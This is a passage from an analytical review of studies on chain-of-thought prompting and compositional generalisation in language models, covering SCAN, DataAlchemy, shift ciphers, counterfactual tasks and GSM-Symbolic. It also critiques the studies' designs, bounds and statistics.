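The difference was even larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands into sequences of actions. "Look thrice after jump", for example, means one jump followed by three looks. The researchers used the version of SCAN that tests longer action sequences than its training set contains. The same GPT-3 model got 99.7% right with least-to-most prompting, 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% with direct answers. The least-to-most and chain-of-thought prompts contained the same 14 examples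 of how to translate commands, and the least-to-most prompt added eight examples of how to split a long command into short ones.

These results show that a model can apply a method from its prompt to problems much longer than the examples, but they depend on a good deal of human work. The researchers wrote the instructions for dividing up each task and chose the 14 SCAN examples to cover the meaning of all the commands. In the last-letter task, the model received the shorter lists one at a time, so it never had to keep track of its position in the full list. This evidence weakens Stechly and colleagues' claim that models can't learn procedures from examples more than it weakens their practical complaint that good results require a lot of labour for each kind of problem.

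Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, went further and used the prompt to teach whole algorithms. They present an algorithm as a skill, teach several skills together, show how to combine them and have the model use them as tools within larger problems. Compared with the best earlier prompts, this reduced errors about tenfold on long parity problems (whether a count is odd or even, as in the coin-flip task), ninefold on addition, fivefold on multiplication and twofold on subtraction. These are relative reductions, so many errors may remain. For example, a twofold reduction from 60% wrong leaves 30% wrong.

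### Correct operations and wrong answers

Stechly and colleagues used their arithmetic task to test whether accumulating errors explain the failures on long problems, as Dziri and colleagues had proposed for multiplication and other tasks. In the arithmetic task, every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9, so only 118 operations are possible: 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions. They gave all 118 to GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Every model got all of them right, at several settings for how randomly it picks its tokens.

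An operation that never fails adds no errors, however many times a chain repeats it. Stechly and colleagues therefore reject accumulating error as the explanation for the models' failures on this task. In their view, the models can carry out the steps of the algorithm but can't learn the algorithm from the examples.

However, each step in a chain involves more than arithmetic. The prompt's format requires the model to copy out the expression with the latest result in place, find the innermost pair of brackets and then do the arithmetic. The 118 questions test only the arithmetic. If the model made a mistake in copying or finding the brackets at 3% of steps, it would get about 46% of 20-step problems wrong even if all its arithmetic were correct. The paper doesn't report how accurate the steps were within chains, so its results can't rule this out.

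The errors in least-to-most prompting suggest that this kind of mistake is common. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues found that most of the model's last-letter mistakes came from joining the letters. For example, it joined "dte" and "w" to get "dte", and "wsn" and "s" to get "wsnss". Very few mistakes came from identifying a letter wrongly, so a test of single words would have found almost nothing wrong. In a similar SCAN error, the model correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions of a turn and a run, but when it had to do this three times, it wrote nine repetitions instead of twelve.

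The last-letter scores also suggest that steps become less reliable in longer chains. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 84.2% of the 4-word lists. If each word had the same chance of causing an error in a 12-word list, it would have solved about 60% (0.842³) of those lists, but it solved 31.8%. Least-to-most prompting, which keeps each step close to the examples, came much closer to its predicted score, solving 74.0% against a predicted 83%. Liang and colleagues' model, which was trained only on single steps, similarly became less reliable in long chains.

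Stechly and colleagues raised accuracy with worked examples from 50.4% to 69.3% by adding a reminder to the arithmetic prompt that every intermediate result is a single digit. The models could already do the operations, so the reminder may have helped GPT-4-Turbo avoid misreading the expression. But the same reminder lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 42.8% when the prompt contained only the instruction to think step by step, and Stechly and colleagues don't explain why.

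A direct test would give the model a correct chain up to some point and check whether it gets the next step right, for expressions of different lengths. This would measure the step risks in Liang and colleagues' theorem. If the model did equally well at every length, the failures would come from small errors accumulating steadily, but if it did worse on longer expressions, they would come from a familiar step becoming harder in an unfamiliar context. The 118 questions show only that the models could do the arithmetic, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

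### Examples with false steps

In several experiments, worked examples with nonsensical steps did surprisingly little damage, though they should do serious damage if models learn a method from the examples. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the steps in their examples so that they no longer logically led to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10 (how many more chocolates the sister has than Leah), 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 has no source in the problem.

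The researchers tested a GPT-3 model on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, 125 questions that each require linking several facts. The GSM8K column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the Bamboogle column gives a score out of 100 for how closely the answers match the correct ones.

| Steps in the examples | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
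| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that examples with invalid reasoning steps achieved over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones, but that figure includes the part of the score the model gets without any steps. Measured by the improvement over prompting without steps, invalid examples kept 73% of the benefit on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle. The correctness of the steps therefore had some effect, but their order and relevance to the question had more.

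In almost all the problems it answered correctly, the model wrote valid steps, as it did after valid examples, instead of copying the invalid reasoning. The examples apparently led it to write steps about the numbers in the question, and the content of those steps came from its training.

Unrelated steps produced a lower score on GSM8K than no steps. One example followed a question about Leah's chocolates with a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair, using different numbers. The researchers read 20 of the chains the model then wrote and found that 15 were irrelevant to the question it was meant to answer. Many returned to the same subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which the researchers suspect are common in the mathematical part of the training data. The final answers in the examples were also wrong because the numbers had changed, which may partly explain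 the low score. When only the wording was unrelated and the numbers and answers stayed the same, the model still solved 32.8% of the questions.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average person. One of its invalid examples claims that "not not True" simplifies to "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, valid examples did best, invalid examples came close behind, and both beat direct answers. The researchers could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex, and results varied a great deal between tasks. They also found mistakes in the standard examples for at least three of the 23 tasks. One example gives 123 as the product of −61 and −3, but 123 is the product of −41 and −3.

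In two of their tests, Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo incorrect examples, and it scored almost as well as it did with correct ones: 96.8% versus 98.9% on coin flips, and 48.2% versus 51.1% on last letters. They don't say what was wrong with the examples, so these figures are hard to interpret. The coin-flip prompt in their appendix may be from this test, since it contains two examples whose steps lead to "no" but whose answer line reads "yes".

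For most of these tasks, the models had probably learned a suitable method in training. Wang and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained partly on chains of thought for both arithmetic and factual questions, and none of their changes to the examples significantly affected its accuracy. Blocksworld seems to be different, since GPT-4 solved 8.8% of single-tower problems when the examples contained plans alone and 59.3% when they also explained how to choose each block. The content of the steps clearly mattered there, although the researchers didn't test whether false explanations would have worked as well.

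Wang and colleagues point out a drawback of relying on training in this way. A model that writes valid steps after invalid examples is ignoring part of its prompt, and it might also ignore a correct description of a method that is rare in its training data. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports a result consistent with this concern. It compares models' answers to logical questions before and after rewording that preserves their logic, and the models didn't handle the two versions reliably. Explaining the rules of equivalence in the prompt, in both ordinary language and formulas, helped only slightly and inconsistently. Some of the remaining gap may have another cause, since rewording can make a question harder even when its logic is unchanged.

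## Experiments that control what the model was trained on

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own models from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew every training example. The models were perfect on the kinds of question they were trained on and failed on almost all others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution.

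The failures are unusually clear examples of improvised answers, because researchers can trace many of them to the training data. However, most of the models were trained on so few kinds of question that they could not have learned what the tests required. The results are therefore weaker evidence about chain-of-thought reasoning in general.

### Two operations on four letters

The setup is called DataAlchemy. Most questions use strings of four letters, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976, and two operations:

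- f₁ moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. It turns HUSP into UHFC.
- f₂ moves the first letter to the end. It turns HUSP into USPH. (The paper's formal definition moves letters the other way, but its examples work like this.)

Each question gives a string and the operations to apply to it, in order. The model first writes a chain of thought, which contains the string after the first operation and the symbol for the remaining operation, and then gives the answer. For example, given HUSP with f₁ then f₂, the model writes UHFC and f₂, then answers HFCU.

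Two properties of these operations affect the results. Applying f₁ twice returns the original string, because 13 + 13 = 26. The operations also commute, so their order doesn't change the answer. With f₂ first, HUSP becomes USPH and then the same HFCU.

The standard model in the experiments has the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but only four layers and about 68,000 parameters.

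### New combinations of operations

The table shows what happened when Zhao and colleagues asked models with different training to apply f₁ twice. An exact match requires both the step and the answer to be correct. The edit distance is the Levenshtein distance, scaled so that 0 is a perfect output.

| Training questions | Exact match (%) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ twice | 100 | 0 |
| f₁ then f₂, f₂ then f₁, and f₂ twice | 0.01 | 0.13 |
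| f₁ then f₂ only | 0 | 0.17 |
| f₂ twice only | 0 | 0.30 |

The model in the last row had never seen the symbol for f₁, so it could not have learned in training what the symbol meant. Its score of 0% is therefore not evidence about its ability to reason.

Every training question for the model in the third row contained both symbols, always in the same order, so the model could reach a perfect training score without using them. When the researchers asked it to apply f₁ twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then wrote f₂ as the remaining operation and answered HFCU. Both the operation and the answer would have been correct for the question it had practised.

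The second row is the most informative, because that model was trained on each operation in both positions and on three of the four possible combinations. A simple shortcut still fits all its training data. Because f₁ and f₂ commute, the two mixed combinations always have the same answer. The model could therefore learn to apply each operation once whenever the question includes f₁, and to apply f₂ twice otherwise. If the question is to apply f₁ twice to HUSP, this shortcut gives HFCU instead of the correct answer, HUSP.

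This shortcut would also produce the 0.01% of correct outputs by coincidence. For strings like ANAN, f₁ and f₂ both give NANA. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues traced a few correct answers in a related test to strings of this kind. They didn't examine the model's internal computation, so the shortcut is only one explanation that fits the scores.

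### When the steps and the answer disagree

The low exact-match scores don't distinguish between two different kinds of failure. In the test with three training combinations, the model's written steps were entirely correct, but nearly all its answers were wrong. Applying f₁ twice begins the same way as applying f₁ then f₂, so a model that follows the familiar combination writes the right intermediate string and makes an error only at the end.

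Conversely, a model that had practised only f₁ then f₂ gave correct answers with wrong steps when the question asked for f₂ then f₁. For HUSP, the correct intermediate step is USPH, but the practised order gives UHFC. Both orders produce the same final answer, HFCU.

Zhao and colleagues call these steps unfaithful. Here, steps are unfaithful if they don't reflect the computation behind the answer, and the result doesn't establish that. The model may well have applied f₁ and then f₂, as it wrote, in which case the steps are faithful even though the procedure is wrong.

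The researchers added a third operation, f₃, to remove the help that models got from commuting operations. This operation reverses the string and doesn't commute with f₂. A model trained only on f₂ then f₃ scored 0% on f₃ then f₂, for both steps and answers. A model trained and tested on the opposite orders also scored 0% on both. These models were again trained on only one combination, so they could fit the training data without using the symbols.

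Models that practised three of the four combinations of f₂ and f₃ did slightly better on the fourth. They gave the correct answer for only 10.25% of strings when the missing combination was f₂ twice, and 9.19% when it was f₃ twice. In the second case, all the written steps were correct. A model that always used the familiar combination starting with the same operation would be right by coincidence when a string's first and third letters matched, which happens in 1 string in 26, or 3.8%. This kind of copying therefore doesn't explain all the correct answers.

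New letters caused failures too. In one test, the training strings contained only letters from A to M and the test strings only letters from N to Z. When the model was asked to apply f₂ and then f₁ to NNNQ, it wrote AACE as its step and NNPR as its answer. The correct step is NNQN and the correct answer is AADA. The training data never showed what f₁ does to the letter N, and the model had no separate knowledge of alphabetical order. The mistake in the first step is more significant because f₂ only rearranges letters, whichever letters they are.

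Exact matches also fell to zero when the test strings rearranged familiar letters, such as BCDA after training on ABCD. A model that had learned the operations in a general form would have solved these.

### Shorter and longer questions

Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. In one example, the model had to apply f₁ and then f₂ to IGLLQ. The correct intermediate step is VTYYD and the correct answer is TYYDV. The model wrote TYY and answered TYYV, which is the correct answer for IGLL, the same string without its fifth letter.

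Part of this rigidity came from how the researchers prepared the data. When they joined the training examples together and cut the text into segments, the model trained on a range of effective lengths, and this variety improved its performance on other lengths without any change to its architecture. Padding each input with blank tokens didn't help.

The number of steps had a similar effect. A model trained only on two-step questions failed on one-step questions, and vice versa. When the researchers mixed the two and kept the total amount of data the same, a larger share of one-step examples improved performance on one-step questions but worsened it on two-step questions.

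In one example from the paper's appendix, a model trained only on applying f₁ twice had to apply it once to AABD. The correct answer is NNOQ. The model wrote NOAZNNOQ, followed by the symbol for f₁, and then answered AABD.

The last four of the eight letters, NNOQ, are the correct answer, though Zhao and colleagues describe all eight as padding that stretches the output to the two-step length of the training examples. The model wrote NNOQ where its training examples have an intermediate step, then continued as those examples do, with another f₁ and the original string. Only the first four letters, NOAZ, have no apparent source.

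To see why the model didn't stop at NNOQ, consider what it could have learned. Since f₁ twice always returns the original string, the final answer in every training example was the string in the question. At least two rules fit these examples perfectly:

- Apply f₁ once for each time its symbol appears.
- Write the string with f₁ applied, then copy the original string as the answer.

For AABD with a single f₁, the first rule gives NNOQ and the second gives AABD. Nothing in the training data favours the first rule. A person would probably still guess the first rule, having learned elsewhere that a repeated symbol usually means a repeated operation, but this model had no other training. The question also ended with the marker that introduces an answer, whereas the training questions ended with the marker that introduces the steps.

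AABD is therefore a clear example of an improvised answer, since it follows the nearest familiar pattern and doesn't account for the one feature of the question that was different. It is poor evidence that chains of thought can't generalise, because nothing in the training data indicated that the number of symbols mattered.

### Changes to the format

To test the effect of question format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the questions at rates from 5% to 30%. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose. Insertions usually reduced accuracy the most, and changes to the letters and operations reduced it more than changes elsewhere.

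Some of these changes affect more than format. Deleting a letter or an operation in DataAlchemy also changes the correct answer, like removing a dish from the restaurant bill in the earlier example. Replacing a letter with a noise token removes information needed for the original answer. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers deleted one of two operations, which left a single f₁ to apply to AAAT. The model wrote NGNGY, but the correct answer was NNNG. This is another question with an unfamiliar number of steps. The tests that insert tokens are better evidence about format because they keep the original letters and operations.

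### Repair with a few new examples

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models that had failed, continuing their training with some examples of the new kind. For new combinations of operations, about 0.015% of the new data was enough for performance to recover quickly. That is about 70 examples if the percentage refers to all 456,976 strings.

The researchers regard fine-tuning as a patch that slightly enlarges the range of questions the model has learned without giving it a general ability. Chengshuai Zhao, the paper's lead author, told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that companies that rely on fine-tuning alone risk having to keep patching their models as new kinds of question appear.

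*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that, for models that analyse sentence structure, more data can extend the range over which a model agrees with the true rule, but that the two must eventually diverge. It cites an earlier experiment in which added training data taught T5, a Google model, to handle nested phrases only to the depth that the data contained. The paper's argument applies to functions that a fixed-depth circuit can compute, so it carries over less directly to chains of thought, which add computation.

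The speed of the repair also counts against the idea that these models only memorise. Seventy examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so a model that recovers after seeing them must be applying what it learned to many strings it hasn't seen with that combination. It seems to have mainly lacked information about what the new combination meant. Both readings can be true, since a model can generalise widely across strings but very little across combinations.

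Accuracy recovered less for new arrangements of letters. It rose quickly when the fine-tuning examples were close to the test strings, but stayed at its lowest level when they were three edits apart, which is most of a four-letter string. During this fine-tuning, the steps and the answers also improved in accuracy at different rates, so the model could learn to give correct answers before it wrote correct steps, or the reverse.

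### What the mathematical bound allows

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound on the model's error on new questions. In the form that their appendix derives, it is

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B × TV + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

- R_test is the average loss on the new distribution of questions.
- R̂_train is the average loss on the n training examples.
- B is the largest possible loss.
- TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of questions, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.
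- δ is the chance that the bound fails because of an unlucky training sample.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, so B is 1. With a training error of 1%, a distance of 0.1 and 456,976 examples, the bound on the new error at 95% confidence is 0.01 + 0.2 + 0.002, or about 21%.

This is only an upper bound on the model's error, so the error can stay low even as the bound rises with distance from the training distribution. Zhao and colleagues use the bound to support the claim that performance must drop outside that distribution, but it can't show this.

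Once the distance reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, so the bound guarantees only that the loss is no greater than the largest possible loss. In the tests of new combinations, none of the test questions appeared in training, so the distance was 1 however similar the new combination was to the old ones. Training on f₁ then f₂ and testing on the reverse order produced correct answers, while training on f₂ twice and testing on f₁ twice produced none, but the distance is the same in both cases. A sharper proof could replace 2B with B, because the loss is never negative, but the bound would still guarantee nothing at a distance of 1.

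The last term has a different problem. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true average. This works for a model's losses if the examples played no part in choosing the model, but the proof applies it to the examples the model trained on. A model that had memorised those examples would have zero loss on them, whatever its loss on other examples from the same distribution. Measuring the loss on a separate sample would fix this, as would a larger term that allows for all the models training could have produced, but neither would fix the problem with the distance.

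According to a second theorem in the appendix, the chance of a correct output falls exponentially as a question's unfamiliarity score rises past a threshold. But the proof assumes that each unfamiliar letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, which already implies exponential decline. The threshold is also zero or negative, since it is the logarithm of a probability divided by a positive number. The theorem therefore describes how performance might fall, and only experiments can show whether it does.

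### Tiny models or narrow training

Soon after the paper's first version appeared in August 2025, Goedecke argued in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that such small experiments can't support broad claims about reasoning models. He objects, among other things, that DataAlchemy involves computation but no reasoning. Each step has only one correct continuation, so the model never has to choose between approaches, and its training chains contain no words such as "wait" that would let it detect a mistake and switch approaches.

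This is a sound objection to applying the results to models that check their own work, because DataAlchemy gives the model no examples from which to learn the error recovery in the earlier formula. But the objection doesn't explain why the model fails, since following a fixed procedure should be easier than choosing one.

Goedecke also points out that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also rely on familiar templates and do badly outside their own fields. This objection applies mainly to the word "mirage", which implies a standard of real reasoning that the paper never defines. A fair comparison would be difficult, though, because people already have a lifetime of experience with letters and instructions.

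His remaining objection is that the model is too small for the results to hold at a billion parameters or more. He puts it at about 600,000 parameters, which is more than the standard model has. Later tests largely resolve this doubt. Zhao and colleagues published the paper in July 2026 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, and its current version covers models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch in two architectures. Larger models did better on familiar and nearly familiar questions but failed in the same way on more distant ones. They also tended to keep writing fluent steps while their answers got worse.

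The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Before fine-tuning, both gave random answers to DataAlchemy questions. The table shows the percentage of exact matches afterwards.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination, two steps | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| Partly or wholly unfamiliar operations | 0 | 0 |
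| One step | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09 | 0.22 |

These results make it unlikely that the original models failed only because they were small. They don't test the objection that the training was too narrow, because the larger models received the same kind of training. Fine-tuning took 24,000 updates of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples. If all of these examples used one combination of operations, the model went through the full set of strings almost seven times. That much training on a single pattern can teach even a capable model to produce that pattern whatever the question.

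A study with more varied training got very different results from similarly small models. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained three-layer models on sequences of two to six steps built from six operations. They trained on a random 80% of the sequences of each length and tested on the rest. Models that wrote out the intermediate results were nearly perfect on the new sequences at every length, even when the operations were arbitrary letter substitutions, of which f₁ is a simple example. Models that gave only the answer scored zero on the substitutions when no two sequences had the same overall effect.

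Pruthi and colleagues then made the training less even, so that some operations appeared mostly in certain positions in training and in others in the test. They measured this mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more common something is in the test than in training. Both kinds of model became steadily less accurate as the mismatch grew.

By the same measure, the most informative test in DataAlchemy is demanding. If the three training combinations are equally common, f₁ comes first in a third of the training questions and in all the test questions. The divergence is log 3, or about 1.1, for both the first and second positions. For pairs of neighbouring operations it is infinite, because f₁ never follows f₁ in training. On the substitution tasks, the models that wrote out steps coped with differences in pair frequency except in extreme cases, such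 as pairs that never occurred in training. With only two operations, leaving out any combination creates such a case.

In an earlier study, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that small models trained on limited data could generalise to a very large number of new combinations of operations, and did so better when they wrote out the steps. But when the order of operations in the training data was biased, the models could not perform some combinations.

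Pruthi and colleagues found that models trained on sequences of one length did well only on similar lengths, even when they wrote out their steps, which partly supports Zhao and colleagues' findings on length. But Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three-step chains that recorded the remaining operations, and it still solved most nine-step questions. So chains of thought do not always fail on new lengths as completely as they did at one and three steps in DataAlchemy.

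Variety also seems to matter in larger models. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve chains of three to five problems only if its earlier training had included some chains of two. Being able to solve the individual problems wasn't enough. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on new combinations of programming skills rose from almost zero to 60–70% after reinforcement learning, but it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

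The tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 don't show how such models handle combinations of things they learned in their original, much more varied training. DataAlchemy can't test this, because its symbols mean nothing to a model before fine-tuning. Researchers could test it more directly by explaining f₁ and f₂ in plain language and asking an unmodified model to apply them, but they would then no longer know exactly what the model had seen in training.

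## Rare tasks and altered problems in large pretrained models

The training data of commercial models are mostly unknown, so researchers use pairs of tasks that need the same procedure but differ in how familiar they are. They compare a common version of a task with rare ones, or alter the rules, numbers or wording of a familiar problem. A model that has learned the procedure in a general form should do about equally well on both the familiar and unfamiliar versions.

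Models from 2023 to early 2025 usually did worse on the unfamiliar version of a task, sometimes by more than half. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because the rare version may not have been rare in training and the altered version may be harder than the original.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, or rot-3, CAT becomes FDW, and a reader decodes it by moving each letter back 3 places. The procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but some are far more common online. Forum users hide spoilers and puzzle solutions with rot-13, and tutorials often use rot-1 and rot-3.

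In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model on all 25 shift ciphers. Each prompt explained the cipher, worked through an example letter by letter, and gave one coded string of seven letters to decode. The researchers also varied how probable the correct answer was as English text, as scored by GPT-2. The answers ranged from words such as "mariner" and "shrines", which were the most probable, to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

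In a shift cipher, each letter is moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 scored zero on most shift sizes when it answered directly, and averaged 32% when it wrote out its decoding letter by letter. With the decoding written out, its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then rose again towards 25. This suggests that the model counts in whichever direction is shorter, since moving a letter forward one place undoes a shift of 25.

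GPT-4 also seems to confuse the two directions for decoding a shifted letter. With a shift of 20, CAT becomes WUN. Moving the W back 20 places or forward 6 recovers the C, but moving it back 6 gives Q. For shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 made this kind of mistake often enough to produce a second peak in the distribution of the letters it produced.

Rot-13 needs the most counting when letters can be shifted in either direction, yet accuracy jumped on it. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorisation. Part of it may have a simpler cause. Moving 13 places forward or back gives the same letter, so a model that confuses the directions can still reach the right one.

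The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. With rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the ordinary words and 26% of the nonsense strings. A regression analysis found significant effects for the probability of the answer, the number of places to count and how often the shift appears online. The analysis took the shift frequencies from C4, a public collection of web pages, and assumed that GPT-4's training data had similar proportions.

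### Right letters and wrong words

The researchers checked the letters in the chain separately from the final word. The table gives GPT-4's results on 100 strings of each kind.

| Letters in the chain | Final answer | Rot-4, words | Rot-4, nonsense | Rot-13, words | Rot-13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| All right | Wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Some wrong | Right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
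| Some wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

At rot-13, GPT-4 got every letter right in its chain for 16 of the 100 words and 16 of the 100 nonsense strings. The whole difference between 70% and 26% in final accuracy therefore arose after the chain, when the model put the letters together. Rot-13 chains were less accurate than rot-4 chains, as expected from the extra counting, but the final answers were better. This makes memorisation a more convincing explanation, because most of the correct rot-13 answers didn't follow from the written letters.

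Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can reach a rot-13 answer either through its chain or directly from the coded text. They also describe how the model can answer with a probable word instead of the letters in its chain. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, for example, it may answer "STAY". This corrects the answer if the Z was a mistake, but introduces an error if the message really was "STAZ", as it might be for a password or an unusual surname. These chains are better evidence of unfaithfulness than the mismatched steps in DataAlchemy, because the model's answer often differs from what its steps spell.

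Writing out the letters still contributed to accuracy. When the prompt told GPT-4 to write an asterisk for each letter and think of the letter silently, accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers. Many of its answers were then related to security or programming, including "encryption" and "Instagram". These improvised answers fit the subject of the prompt but have no connection with the coded text.

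GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a version of the task with numbers in place of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues take this as proof that it could do the reasoning the cipher requires. But the number version is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require finding each letter's position in the alphabet. When the prompt for the letter version included those positions and the same arithmetic, accuracy improved but was still highest for rot-13.

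The researchers conclude that GPT-4 follows the procedure unreliably and also relies on memory and favors answers that look likely. The results support this for one task and for models from 2023 and 2024. A test that scored only GPT-4's final answers for ordinary words in rot-13 would have greatly overestimated its ability to carry out the steps.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one rule in each of 11 familiar tasks but kept the procedure the same. For example, they posed addition problems in unusual number bases.

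In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries over at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.
3. The answer is 63.

The same digits in base 10 give 62, so a model that defaults to base 10 produces an answer that looks reasonable but is wrong by one.

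The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, when prompted to think step by step. The last column gives its score on a simpler question about the new rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Altered version | Understood the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
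| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Giving coordinates of objects | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Deducing conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 usually understood the new rule, so most failures came from applying it. In a drawing task, GPT-4 could place a line correctly on an upside-down canvas but drew the house upright instead of upside down. In the chess task, random guessing would score 50%.

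Familiarity with a base seemed to matter more than its closeness to base 10. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both common in computing, and 56.5% in base 11. Writing out steps helped in base 9, where direct answers scored 23.4%, but lowered accuracy in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorised results without learning how to derive them, in which case asking it to write out the steps creates errors.

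Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress that the gap between base 9 and base 10 remained and that the improvement was levelling off. But a model must be able to carry out most of the steps to reach 88.4%, so GPT-4 evidently had much of the procedure and often failed to use it when the prompt contained only the rule.

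Wu and colleagues raise several objections to their own design. Base-9 sums have more digits on average than base-10 sums, so they may be slightly harder. Some of the altered tasks probably appeared in the training data, which would make the models look more flexible than they are. People might also do worse under the new rules, at least at first. The researchers expect people would cope with enough time, but they didn't test any human participants.

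Wu and colleagues also found that models and questions with high scores on the usual version tended to have high scores on the altered one. This is hard to explain if models only recite, so they treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a scale.

### School problems with new numbers

Both studies used tasks that few people need. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead altered ordinary school math problems from GSM8K, turning 100 of its questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. GSM8K dates from 2021 and is so widely used that many models may have trained on its questions.

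They also made some questions longer by adding clauses. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which is $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings the cost down to $18.

Another set of altered problems adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

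The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models. All of them received eight worked examples.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
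| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The results for new names and numbers support this only weakly. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, use the paper as a case study in poor statistics. They object that it treats the score on the original questions as exact, although that score comes from only 100 questions. With a test that allows for this, the differences are no longer significant.

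The 3.3-point drop for o1-preview could easily be chance, because a score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Gemma 2's drop of 7.9 points is close to the usual threshold for significance. Of the 25 models, 22 did better on the originals than on the new versions, but these aren't 25 independent results. The models all answered the same questions, and five pairs of related models have identical scores on the new versions.

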